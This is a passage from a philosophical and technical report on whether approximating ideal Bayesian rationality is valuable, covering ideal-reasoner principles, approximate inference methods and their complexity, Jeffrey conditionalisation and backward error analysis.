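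One reply is to limit the thesis to norms that do not depend on a person's evidence. Probabilism is the obvious example, since we can measure how far a person's credences are from the nearest coherent set without knowing what that person has learned. Daoust objects that this leaves out most Bayesian norms, including conditionalisation and the Principal Principle. He is right, but the reply still works for measures of incoherence. A coherent set can even include a credence of 1 in "I am not ideally rational", although an ideal reasoner who adopted it would be mistaken.

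Daoust also considers replacing the counterpart with an ideal adviser, who knows all about the person's faults. An adviser can know that the woman reasons badly without reasoning badly himself. But, like the adviser in Karlan's argument, he would often recommend something other than conditionalisation, so he gives people no reason to care about the Bayesian ideal. Daoust's other substitute is to satisfy as many ideal norms as possible, which fails for the person stuck at 0.6. Aiming at the truth would also avoid the problem, but it would abandon the ideal that the thesis was meant to defend.

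Daoust argues against setting aside what people know about their own rationality, because they can respond to this knowledge well or badly. It even matters for some Bayesian norms. One requires people to expect their own standards of reasoning to be the most accurate, so someone who learns that another standard is better should switch to it.

Daoust mentions in passing what may be the best reply to his argument. He allows that an ideal reasoner could have misleading evidence that she was irrational, even though she could not know that she was. So the woman could have an ideal counterpart who remembers the same answer about Linda and has read the same paper. The counterpart should also be quite confident that she is bad at probability, and their credences can be compared. Daoust's argument then works only if evidence consists of what a person knows, as some philosophers think, or if the ideal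 requires a perfect past as well as a perfect present. Even so, the comparison may be of little use, because the counterpart would be certain of every logical truth while strongly suspecting that she was bad at logic, and it isn't obvious that anyone should try to resemble her.

### Guessing what an ideal reasoner would expect

An imperfect person might also treat the ideal reasoner as an expert. In *Whose expected value?*, Clifton (2025) develops this idea to make sense of how effective altruists talk. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and often speak of "the" expected value of a project as though it were a fact about the world. Clifton suggests that they mean the expected value that a far more powerful reasoner would assign on the same evidence. He asks what it would mean to approximate such a reasoner, why being closer would matter, and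 how anyone could know that a method brought them closer. He proposes that we form opinions about what the ideal reasoner would think.

His principle, Ideal Reflection, concerns two unknown quantities X and Y, such as the total welfare that two projects would produce. If E stands for a person's own expectations and E\* for the ideal reasoner's, then

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E\*[X]] > E[E\*[Y]].

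People should expect one project to do more good than another exactly when they expect that the ideal reasoner would expect the same. Clifton does not assume that people can put numbers on either expectation.

This avoids Professor Procrastinate's mistake. An ideal reasoner considering the professor's options would expect little good to come of his accepting, because she would take his habits into account. The professor can adopt her opinion of what he should do without copying what she would do in his place.

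Sometimes, however, the principle gives no guidance. If Ruth wonders whether a long number is prime, the ideal reasoner is certain of the correct answer. Ruth's expectation of the ideal credence is then just her own credence that the number is prime, so deferring to it changes nothing. The principle is more useful when she has a hunch but suspects that she has overlooked something. Suppose she is 70% confident that the government will win but hasn't compared the fifty polls on her desk. If she thinks a careful reader of the polls could end up anywhere between 40% and 70%, she has a reason to lower her own figure.

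Ideal Reflection also faces a technical problem. Christensen and the philosopher Adam Elga used a puzzle about a clock without markings to criticise a related principle. Suppose a person who glances at the clock can tell where the minute hand is only to within a minute. If it points to 20, her evidence supports a credence of one third in each of 19, 20 and 21. Suppose she has these credences. She can't be sure exactly where the hand is, so she can't be sure which credences are ideal. The ideal credence in 20 is one third in all three positions, so that is what she expects it to be. But the ideal credence in 19 is zero if the hand is at 21, so she expects the ideal credence in 19 to be only two ninths. By Ideal Reflection, she should therefore think 20 more likely than 19, even though her evidence supports them equally.

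*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* contains a reply to Christensen and Elga, on the grounds that ideal agents should be subject only to random errors and the puzzle involves systematic ones. If the reply fails, deferring to the ideal can mislead even someone with perfect credences.

Clifton raises a more basic doubt about whether "the ideal reasoner" picks out anyone in particular. Describing her requires choosing her starting credences and how she reflects on philosophical questions, and there may be no uniquely correct choice. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that people are often unable to compare actions by their total consequences. The first premise is a similar principle, that to prefer one action to another on these grounds, a person must in some sense expect an idealised version of herself to assign it a higher expected value. But if she understands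 the consequences only vaguely, she has no argument for expecting the idealised value to be higher, lower or equal. DiGiovanni thinks everyone understands their effects on the whole future only that vaguely.

Critics reply that people can use rules of thumb without comparing expected values. DiGiovanni answers that somebody still has to explain why a rule of thumb is likely to agree with the idealised judgement. Another objection is that people reason with crude models in everyday life and are not clueless there. DiGiovanni accepts this, because people in such cases understand how things work and have a record of success with similar problems. Vagueness invalidates the comparison only when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

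If this is right, imagining an ideal reasoner gives us little guidance. A forecaster's good record with similar elections is already a reason to trust her, and it adds little to say that an ideal reasoner would probably agree. When there is no record and no good theory, imagining the ideal reasoner doesn't provide one. It can still make people less confident by reminding them how much a better reasoner would notice. Clifton expects this to be the main practical effect.

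### Where closer is still better

Closeness to an ideal may still be valuable. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem is about ratios, so the best attainable state may still share some of the ideal's amounts. He also suggests that things valuable in themselves contribute separately to the total, and that more of each is always better. In that case, he thinks, the best attainable state may be the one closest to the ideal. This holds only if distance is measured by the value lost. Suppose one good is worth ten times as much as another. A state with 70% of the more valuable good and all of the other is closer to the ideal, in ordinary distance, than a state with all of the more valuable good and half of the other, but it is worse.

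For credences, ordinary distance and lost value can coincide. If a person's credences are c₁, …, cₙ and the ideal ones are p₁, …, pₙ, then by the Brier score, and according to the ideal credences,

expected inaccuracy = Σ(cᵢ − pᵢ)² + Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second sum does not depend on the person. So whatever stops her from reaching the ideal credences, among those she can reach, the ones with the smallest squared distance from the ideal have the lowest expected inaccuracy. For the person stuck at 0.6, a credence of 0.5 in not-P gives a squared distance of 0.01 and an expected inaccuracy of 0.51, while a credence of 0.4 gives 0.02 and 0.52. The same holds for other strictly proper scores if squared distance is replaced by the distance that matches the score.

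This is the strongest version of the approximation thesis to survive. It applies to the credences a person ends up with, not to how people form their opinions or how long they spend on them. The ideal has to be the credences that her evidence supports, since coherence alone would have led her to a credence of 0.4. This version also doesn't apply where ideals conflict or where nobody can say what the evidence supports.

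Economists disagree about what to do in that sort of ignorance. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when nobody can find the second-best policy, following the ideal rules piecemeal is best under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012) rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, stressing that the effect of any one policy varies with the context. If someone with incoherent credences can change all of them, she is in a better position than the economists, because De Bona and Staffel's path towards coherence guarantees her a gain. She has no such guarantee if she can change only some of her credences.

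## What makes one approximation to Bayesian inference better than another?

Statisticians and programmers often can't finish the calculation that the Bayesian ideal requires. They have written down their prior credences and how probable each hypothesis makes the data, but they can't work out the posterior, the credences that conditionalisation would give them. So they use the answer from a procedure that needs less computation. Different procedures give different answers, and closeness to the exact answer is a poor criterion for choosing between them.

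### Why exact updating is expensive

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which 0.1% of people have a certain disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises a patient's probability of having the disease to about 1%. Five tests are much harder to interpret than one, because their errors may be related and often nobody has data on how. If whatever causes a false positive on one test also causes false positives on others, a doctor who treats the tests as independent will adjust the probability too far.

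Even a doctor with that data may be unable to finish the sum. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the rule is

P(h | e) = P(h) P(e | h) / Σ P(h′) P(e | h′),

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′. The top line is easy for any one hypothesis. But if a hypothesis is a complete list of which of 40 conditions a patient has, the bottom line has 2⁴⁰ terms, which is more than a trillion.

### Sampling and fitting

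Monte Carlo methods replace the sum with random simulation. In the simplest version, rejection sampling, a program generates simulated patients according to the prior, gives each of them test results according to the model, and discards everyone whose results differ from the real patient's. It then estimates the probability of disease as the proportion of the remaining patients who have it. If 50,000 remain, the estimate is within 0.01 of the exact answer at least 95% of the time, however many conditions the model includes. The method is inefficient when the evidence is rare, and the more detailed the evidence, the rarer it is. If only one patient in a million would have these results, the program has to generate about 50 billion patients to keep 50,000.

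Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this waste by repeatedly proposing a small change to its current hypothesis. It accepts the change if the new hypothesis is more probable given the evidence, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new hypothesis's probability divided by the current one's. The intractable sum is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio. In the long run, the program visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. But Farquhar (2022) points out in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* that nobody can be sure a given run was long enough.

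A short run can be badly misleading. Suppose the police are almost certain that exactly one of two equally likely suspects committed a burglary. The probability that both did it is 0.0001, and so is the probability that neither did. A program that updates the guilt of one suspect at a time can only get from "the first alone" to "the second alone" through one of those improbable states, which takes about 10,000 steps on average. A run of 1,000 steps will probably stay with the same suspect throughout, and its output will look settled.

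Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. The programmer chooses a family of simple distributions, often those that treat all the unknowns as independent, and the program looks for the member q that is nearest to the posterior. "Nearest" means having the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q / posterior). The program can't calculate this directly, because it doesn't know the posterior, but

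log P(e) = L(q) + divergence of q from the posterior,

and L(q) depends only on q, the prior and the likelihoods. Since P(e) is fixed, whatever raises L(q) lowers the divergence by the same amount. The program can therefore tell that it is improving, but not how far it still has to go, since P(e) is the sum it was trying to avoid. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* lists two conditions for success: the family must contain a good approximation, and the method must then pick it.

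In the burglary case, no independent distribution is close to the posterior. The middle row of the table shows the best approximation that variational inference can find among them. The bottom row shows the independent distribution q that instead minimizes the average of log(posterior / q) under the posterior, which is the same divergence in the other direction.

| | First suspect only | Second suspect only | Both | Neither |
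|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Variational inference | 0.9996 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Divergence reversed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Variational inference gives the first suspect a probability of guilt close to 1, although the evidence favors neither suspect and the method could equally well have settled on the second. It is right, however, that there was one burglar. The bottom row gives the correct probability for each suspect taken separately, 50%, but it also gives a probability of one half to both or neither being guilty, which the police have practically ruled out.

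### Is there a method that always works?

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the result holds because a network can encode a logical formula. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) uses the example "neither x₁ nor x₂ is true, and x₃ is not true either". In the network, a fair coin decides whether each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true, and other variables work out whether the whole formula is true. One of the eight combinations satisfies the formula, so its probability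 is 1/8. A longer formula likewise has a probability above zero exactly when some combination satisfies it, and finding out whether one does is a standard NP-hard problem.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard, for any guaranteed error below one half. That is a very weak guarantee, since always answering 0.5 is never wrong by more than one half. Yet a program that met it would let us solve the puzzle. We would first use it to estimate the probability that x₁ is true given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the exact probability can't be 0, so if the formula has a solution, it has one in which x₁ is true. If the estimate is less than 0.5, the exact probability can't be 1, so if the formula has a solution, it has one in which x₁ is false. We would fix x₁ accordingly, repeat this for each remaining variable,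 and then check whether the resulting combination works.

These results rule out fast methods only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast method of solution. For randomised methods they need a slightly stronger assumption, which most experts also accept. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow believes it but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Two related results from autumn 2026 leave Cooper's result and Dagum and Luby's dependent on these assumptions. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow such problems must be. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm, which decides whether logical formulas in a large class have solutions, and even counts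 the solutions, in less than exponential time. It is still far from fast in the sense that matters here. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm could count the solutions to NP problems, which is what exact inference amounts to in the worst case.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij used results of this kind in a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, to challenge a common defence of Bayesian models in cognitive science. When critics objected that no brain could carry out the calculations in these models, modellers tended to answer that the brain approximates them. The letter's example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability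 is nearly as high, or even one whose probability exceeds some fixed level, however low. Modellers whose programs run quickly have therefore tested them on a special class of inputs, and should say what is special about it.

### What restrictions on the problem change

The best-known restriction is on a network's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. Exact inference is fast if the treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values. *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) offered a proof, assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, that no fast method could handle networks of unlimited treewidth. The theorem no longer has a valid proof, though it may still be true.

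Approximation works under different restrictions, which Kwisthout collects.

| Restriction | Exact inference | Approximation by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hard | Hard |
| Low treewidth, few values per variable | Fast | Not needed |
| Evidence that is not too rare | Hard | Fast, for a fixed absolute error |
| No extreme probabilities, few pieces of evidence | Hard | Fast, for a fixed relative error |

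The last row comes from later work by Dagum and Luby. "Extreme" refers to how strongly one variable can affect another, so a probability that only varies between 0.001 and 0.002 is harmless. The logical puzzle requires variables that completely determine others, which is why Huggins concludes that determinism causes the trouble. Cooper himself turned to sampling. *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) gives a method that is efficient in many circumstances.

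The title of the 2011 letter is therefore a little too strong. Approximation doesn't help with every network, but it works in the last two rows of the table, where exact calculation is infeasible. The letter is right that someone has to show that the problems people actually face belong in one of those rows.

### Close to the truth and bad for the decision

Suppose a disaster that would cost 10,000 has a probability of 0.01, and protection against it costs 50. Going without protection costs 100 on average, so buying it is better. One approximation puts the probability at 0 and another at 0.05. The first is closer to the truth, with an error of 0.01 instead of 0.04, but anyone who relies on it will go unprotected. The second leads to the right decision, as does any estimate above 0.005.

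Sampling can easily produce the harmful estimate of 0, since a hundred simulated years contain no disaster about 37% of the time. Measuring errors as ratios would help here, because 0.05 is within a factor of five of the truth and 0 is not within any factor. But if protection cost 300, it would no longer be worth buying. The estimate of 0 would then lead to the right decision, and the estimate of 0.05 would waste 200. The truth and the estimates are the same in both cases, so no measure of the distance between them can rank the estimates correctly in both.

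This is consistent with the fact that, by the Brier score, the credences closest to the ideal ones also have the lowest expected inaccuracy, because the Brier score in effect averages over many decisions. If the price of protection were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000, someone who relied on the estimate of 0 would lose 0.5 on average compared with an ideal reasoner, and someone who relied on 0.05 would lose 8. The ratio of these losses, 1 to 16, is the same as the ratio of the squared errors. So closeness is a reasonable guide for people who have no idea what they will use their credences for, but someone who knows the price of protection can do better.

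### Judging an approximation by what it is used for

Farquhar reaches a similar conclusion about machine learning. The classic arguments for Bayesian inference classify reasoners as either rational or irrational, and every practical method counts as irrational. Farquhar wants a spectrum instead. Distance from the exact posterior does not give a single ranking of methods, because there are several measures of distance and the best method by one may not be the best by another, as the burglary table shows. He doubts that anyone can choose between these measures without saying what the approximation is for and what kind of data it will be used on. He therefore proposes judging an approximation by its expected utility on a task, estimated from its predictions about unseen data.

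His main example is neural networks, which make predictions using many adjustable weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights. In the 1990s the physicist David MacKay dismissed approximations that treat the weights as independent, because they are strongly correlated in the exact posterior. Many researchers therefore developed slower methods that track the correlations. For a layer of K units, the time needed grows as K² if the weights are treated as independent, and as K¹² in one method that tracks every correlation.

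But people mostly care about a network's predictions, and very different distributions over the weights can produce the same ones, so a crude approximation to the posterior over the weights may still match its predictions closely. Farquhar proves that in a network with at least two hidden layers, a distribution that treats the weights as independent can reproduce the predictions of any posterior as closely as one likes, provided that the layers are wide enough. He doesn't prove that the usual methods find these good approximations, though in his experiments simple methods did about as well as elaborate ones.

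Farquhar also wants to test for particular strengths of exact Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian can use the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next without losing anything, so one test gives a program its data in batches. An exact Bayesian also knows where she is most uncertain, so another test lets the program choose which examples to learn from. This second test turned out to be misleading, because choosing the examples biases the sample, and that bias can happen to cancel out other errors. Farquhar found that removing the bias could reverse the ranking of the methods.

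The disaster example shows a more general weakness of judging by results. About 60% of the time, fifty years of records contain no disaster. On such records, the estimate of 0 looks perfect and the estimate of 0.05 seems to waste 50 a year. Farquhar accepts that his method assumes future data will resemble past data. That assumption is true here, but the test still fails because the important event is rare. Noticing the failure requires some other reason to think the probability is about 0.01, and finding one takes the good reasoning about probabilities that the test was supposed to identify.

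In *Calibrated Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Xing, Nicholls and Lee use another test, which needs no records. They estimate coverage, or how often the ranges that a method reports contain the true value. One draws a value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the approximation on those data, and checks whether its 95% range contains the value. Over many repetitions, it should do so 95% of the time. This test exposes overconfidence like that of variational inference about the burglary. But a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass, so good coverage alone does not show that an approximation is good.

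### Exact reasoning in a small world

One can also simplify the problem and solve the simpler version exactly. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of expected utility its classic foundations in 1954, thought that people could apply it only to what he called small worlds, which leave out most differences between possible states of the world. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth. The small world has two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. A perfect Bayesian would also consider everything else that might depend on the omelette.

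Kathryn Laskey, in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asks what justifies coherence inside a small world when the usual arguments for it concern a person's beliefs as a whole. She imagines a forecaster who has a long list of models and believes that one of them is correct. Ideally the forecaster would average all their forecasts, weighted by the models' probabilities, but she can only handle two models at once. So she forecasts with her current model and picks another at random for comparison. She switches if the new model's prior probability, multiplied by the probability it gives to all the data so far, is higher than the same product for the current model. Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct and the forecaster keeps returning to every model on the list, her forecasts will converge on those of the correct model. The forecaster's opinions will change much as Thomas Kuhn said scientific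 theories do, with long periods of small adjustments and an occasional revolution.

The proof requires her to remember all her data. If she compares models only on what she has seen since she picked the new one, she never stops switching between them. Suppose a coin is fair, and she compares the fair-coin model with an equally plausible one that gives heads a 60% chance. After ten tosses, she will abandon the correct model 38% of the time. After a hundred, she will abandon it about 14% of the time. But with longer trials, she also takes longer to drop a bad model.

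In this theory, the ideal is the standard that the forecaster's shortcuts eventually meet. Laskey assumes only that the forecaster would prefer the larger model if she could compute it, not that she has hidden beliefs about the whole world. But Laskey admits that real forecasters can't wait forever, and the theorem doesn't cover how well they will do in the meantime. If no model is correct, the forecaster ends up with the one with the best average logarithmic score, which may not be the best for her decisions. A small-world model that omits a possible disaster gives it zero probability, and no amount of careful reasoning within that model will reveal the omission. A rough calculation in a model that includes the disaster would be more useful.

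### Are minds that approximate Bayes rational?

Many cognitive scientists now describe the mind as approximating Bayesian inference. In one influential model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a rough physical simulation in their heads, perhaps between three and seven times. Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that even if such models succeed completely, they won't show that people are rational by Bayesian standards. Those standards require exact conformity, and approximations can produce well-known fallacies. In one experiment, people rated it more likely that a tower would fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. Supporters of the simulation theory suggest that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene, which may explain the mistake but doesn't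 make the judgment correct.

Levy anticipates the answer that people are at least approximately rational. He thinks something counts as an approximation if somebody deliberately uses it as a substitute that takes less computation than the full solution, or if it comes close to that solution. Physicists who run thousands of simulations meet both conditions, but people looking at towers usually meet neither, since they aren't trying to approximate anything and run far too few simulations. In his view, modellers have confused a model that contains an approximation method with a mind that approximates. Levy says another answer, that people make the best use of limited resources, changes the subject from how well people's beliefs fit the evidence to how well their thinking serves their goals.

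The best reply uses Farquhar's spectrum. Intentions don't matter, since a planet's orbit approximates an ellipse without anyone intending it to. Closeness does matter, and it has to be measured for a particular purpose. Suppose a tower has a 90% chance of falling, given what a person can see. An ideal reasoner would predict that it will fall and be right 90% of the time. Someone who runs five simulations and goes with the majority will be right 89% of the time. Five simulations are therefore very nearly as good as exact inference for predicting falls, though this comparison concerns only the accuracy of people's predictions, not their other goals. How many simulations a limited thinker ought to run is a separate question.

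Five simulations are much worse as a source of credences. Suppose the chance of a fall is 70%, and the chance of a fall with the red bricks in front is 60%. Someone who runs five simulations to estimate the first chance and another five to estimate the second will rate the second higher about a quarter of the time. If she used the same five simulations for both, she could never make that mistake, because every simulated fall with the red bricks in front is also a simulated fall. So people who base each credence on the same number of simulations can differ in whether their credences are coherent.

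The reply concedes to Levy that people whose judgements fit a sampling model do not necessarily judge well, since the model can fit both people who run too few simulations and people who run enough. Telling them apart requires comparing their predictions with what actually happens to the towers.

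## What would it mean for an approximation to displace its ideal?

An approximation displaces its ideal when people can state, justify and apply it as a standard for limited reasoners without referring to the ideal. For example, anyone can test whether five mental simulations are enough to predict falling towers by counting how often the predictions come true, and whether more would help by trying seven. Neither test seems to require an ideal reasoner.

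### Inexact descriptions and imaginary systems

In the philosophy of physics, *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton 2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of a system. An idealisation is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first one.

Suppose a stone of unit mass falls through air that resists it slightly. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction, its speed after t seconds is

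v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

With g = 9.8 and k = 0.01, the stone's speed after one second is 9.75 metres per second. The first term alone, v = gt, gives 9.8, which is an approximation of that speed. A physicist who adds that the stone falls like one in a vacuum has introduced an idealisation, a second stone for which v = gt is exactly true.

One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by discarding the imagined system, such as the vacuum, and keeping the formula, but the reverse is not always possible. Norton considers the ratio of surface area to volume for a sphere of radius 1 that grows without limit in one of three ways.

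| How the sphere grows | Ratio approaches | Infinite shape | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into a longer and longer capsule | 2 | Cylinder | 2 |
| Equally in all directions | 0 | None | None |
| Into a longer and longer ellipsoid | 2.36 | Cylinder | 2 |

Only the capsule gives a successful idealisation. There is no infinite sphere, because every point on its surface would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and no point is. The ellipsoid becomes an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is not the one that the ellipsoids' ratios approach. Norton concludes that even a successful idealisation of this kind is dispensable, since we have already worked out everything useful about it from the finite shapes.

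Theories of rationality use their ideals in both ways. Working out that credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.2 away from the nearest coherent pair only involves comparing sets of numbers, but asking what Ruth's ideal counterpart would believe introduces a second thinker, who may not exist. Daoust's woman who knows that she reasons badly is like the growing sphere. If he is right, no perfectly rational thinker could share her knowledge, but we can still measure how far her credences are from coherence.

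The ellipsoid also has a parallel in reasoning. However fast a reasoner is, there are infinitely many logical truths she has not yet proved, so she always needs a way to handle unproved claims. A logically omniscient reasoner may be the limit of faster and faster reasoners, but she has no unproved claims to handle.

However, Norton's conclusion does not automatically transfer to norms. Physicists add conditions to an infinite system when it behaves differently from large finite ones, until the two match, but Bayesians usually think Ruth should change if she differs from a perfect Bayesian. They don't claim that the perfect reasoner describes anyone, so the fact that people differ from it is not by itself an objection.

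### A test for displacement

Norton was not writing about rationality and offers no test for when a norm has become unnecessary. The test below is this report's own and consists of three questions about a new standard and an old ideal.

1. Can people state the new standard without the ideal?
2. Can they justify it without the ideal?
3. Does the ideal still settle any comparison between the options people actually have?

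The new standard displaces the ideal only if the answers are yes, yes and no. "Be as coherent as you can" fails on the first question. Bounded optimality, which judges a program by its expected performance on a given machine, has more trouble with the second, because somebody has to supply the probabilities used to calculate that expectation. The woman stuck with a credence of 0.6 in P shows why the third question matters. The credences that her evidence supports explain why she should give not-P 0.5 instead of 0.4, so we still need that ideal even though she can't reach it.

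The third question is whether the ideal favours one available option over another, even if no one can find out which. In chess, one move is often better than another under perfect play, although neither player can work out which. This makes perfect play hard to use as a guide, but it still matters which move is better.

An ideal can lose its importance whether or not it is wrong. Suppose a poker player thinks that a perfect player would never bluff. If she played that way, her opponents could safely fold weak hands whenever she bet. Even a player with unlimited powers of calculation would therefore do better to bluff sometimes, which refutes her ideal. Other ideals turn out to be correct only under certain conditions, and elsewhere they are mistaken or give no guidance. Others remain true, but no choice depends on them. Only refutation is a reason to stop believing in an ideal altogether.

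### Learning from uncertain evidence

Ordinary conditionalisation became a special case when the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule in the 1960s. The ordinary rule applies when a person becomes certain of some evidence E. But suppose Ruth hears on a crackling radio that a minister has resigned, or possibly that he has "re-signed" an agreement. She ends up 70% confident that he has gone. If E is his resignation and A is an early election, Jeffrey's rule is

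new P(A) = P(A | E) × new P(E) + P(A | not-E) × new P(not-E).

If Ruth's credence in an early election was 0.8 given a resignation and 0.3 otherwise, it should now be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the radio had been clear and she had become certain of the resignation, the second term would have been zero and her credence would have been 0.8, as the ordinary rule requires.

Jeffrey's rule has one condition, called rigidity. The broadcast may change Ruth's credence in the resignation, but not her credence in an election given a resignation, or given none. Rigidity would fail if the newsreader's excited tone also hinted at an election. When it holds, the rule follows from coherence, because Ruth's new credence in an election must equal the sum above with her new conditional credences, which are the same as her old ones. *Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin 2019) also mentions a Dutch book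 argument that, if rigidity holds, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who updates differently.

People can state and justify Jeffrey's rule without assuming that evidence is ever certain, but they still need coherence, so the rule replaces only part of the Bayesian ideal.

Trpin argues that Jeffrey's rule is not always safe, even when rigidity holds and none of the observations is misleading. Suppose a woman thinks a coin is equally likely to have two heads or to be an ordinary-looking coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In fact it has two heads. She watches each toss in poor light and ends up 70% confident that it landed heads, which it did. If she uses the rule with these numbers, after 100 tosses she will be about 98% sure that the coin is the ordinary-looking one.

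The mistake is in the 0.7. Before the first toss, her credence in heads was already 0.85, halfway between 1 and 0.7, so a glimpse that favours heads should have raised it. If such a glimpse is 7/3 times as likely when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails, her credence should have risen to 0.93. Jeffrey's rule adjusts the rest of her opinions to fit a new credence in E, but it doesn't help her choose that credence.

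A defender of the ordinary rule could argue from this example that nobody needs Jeffrey's rule if they describe their evidence properly. The woman was never certain that the coin had landed heads, but she could be certain that it had looked like heads, and conditionalising on that would give her 0.93. But the ordinary rule requires a prior credence in the evidence, and Ruth probably had none in hearing exactly that crackle. If she can describe her experience and has suitable prior credences, the ordinary rule still settles which new credence she should adopt. Otherwise, Jeffrey's rule lets her update her other credences to fit whatever credence she has reached.

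Jeffrey's rule is a special case of a more general rule. In *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Wagner (1992) considers evidence that only sets minimum credences. For example, a glimpse of a smudged letter might support a credence of at least 0.7 in "a or o" and at least 0.3 in "o or e". These groups overlap, so the minimums do not determine how likely each group is. If the groups had been "a or o" and "e or i", the minimums would have been exact credences, because they sum to 1, and Jeffrey's rule would have applied.

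### The exact answer to a slightly different question

Numerical analysts, who study how computers calculate, have a method that can make exactness unnecessary. Suppose a builder knows that a square floor has an area of 2 square metres, give or take 0.001, and wants the length of a side. The square root of 2 is 1.41421356…, and her calculator shows 1.4142. The usual way to judge this answer is by its forward error, or distance from the correct answer, which here is about 0.000014.

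Backward error analysis measures how much the problem would have to change for the approximate answer to be exact. The square of 1.4142 is 1.99996164, so 1.4142 is the exact side of a square floor that is 0.00003836 square metres smaller than 2 square metres. The builder's measurement was uncertain by much more than that. For all she knows, 1.4142 is closer to the real length than the square root of 2 is, and she would learn nothing about the floor from more decimal places.

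The mathematician James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis systematically in the 1960s. Fillion (2011), in *Backward Error Analysis as a Model of Computation for Numerical Methods*, notes that Wilkinson credited its first use to Wallace Givens, and that the accompanying theory of how sensitive problems are to their data goes back to Alan Turing. If a problem turns data x into a solution φ(x), and a program returns ŷ instead, the analyst looks for nearby data x̂ such that ŷ = φ(x̂). The backward error is the distance from x to x̂.

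Corless and Fillion (2016), in *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods*, apply backward error analysis to the equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. A rough method gives them 1.16, which is the exact solution of x⁵ − x − 0.9403 = 0. They call the solution of the original equation the "reference" solution, because 1.16 is an exact solution too. If the final 1 were a measurement with an uncertainty of 5%, they would be inclined to accept 1.16, even though 0.9403 is just outside the range. They ask how confident anyone is in the 5%. That is a fair question, but if doubt about the 5% can excuse a value just outside the range, the standard for accepting a solution is no more precise than the estimate of uncertainty.

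One practical advantage is that the builder can check her answer by squaring it, without knowing the square root of 2. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) explains that forward error is rarely available because finding it requires the exact solution, which people were unable to compute. For many problems, a program can find an upper limit on the backward error with little computation.

A small backward error does not guarantee a small forward error. The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has the solution 1. If a program returns 1.01, it has exactly solved x² − 2x + 0.9999 = 0, so an error of 0.0001 in the data has become an error of 0.01 in the answer. Analysts call a problem ill-conditioned if it magnifies errors a lot. But if the constant term was uncertain by 0.0001, the true answer could be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01, or the equation might have no real solution, and reporting exactly 1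 would hide that uncertainty. This is why Fillion, in lectures published as *The semantics and epistemology of accuracy + the epistemology of computational error* (2023), recommends checking the conditioning as well as comparing the backward error with the uncertainty in the model.

The builder doesn't need the exact square root of 2, though she still needs to know what an exact square root is. She can state her standard, that the answer should be exact for some area within the range of her measurement, without mentioning the square root of 2. She can justify it by pointing out that any area in that range might be the real one. Being closer to the square root of 2 doesn't make 1.4142 more useful to her than 1.4143, which is the exact side of a floor of 2.00024 square metres, also well within the range.

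All this depends on what the number is for. If a mathematician wants the square root of exactly 2, each additional correct decimal place is an improvement. *A random walk through experimental mathematics* (2018) likewise notes that backward error is directly useful only in context, although mathematics gains its power by leaving context out.

### Errors in calculation as errors in the model

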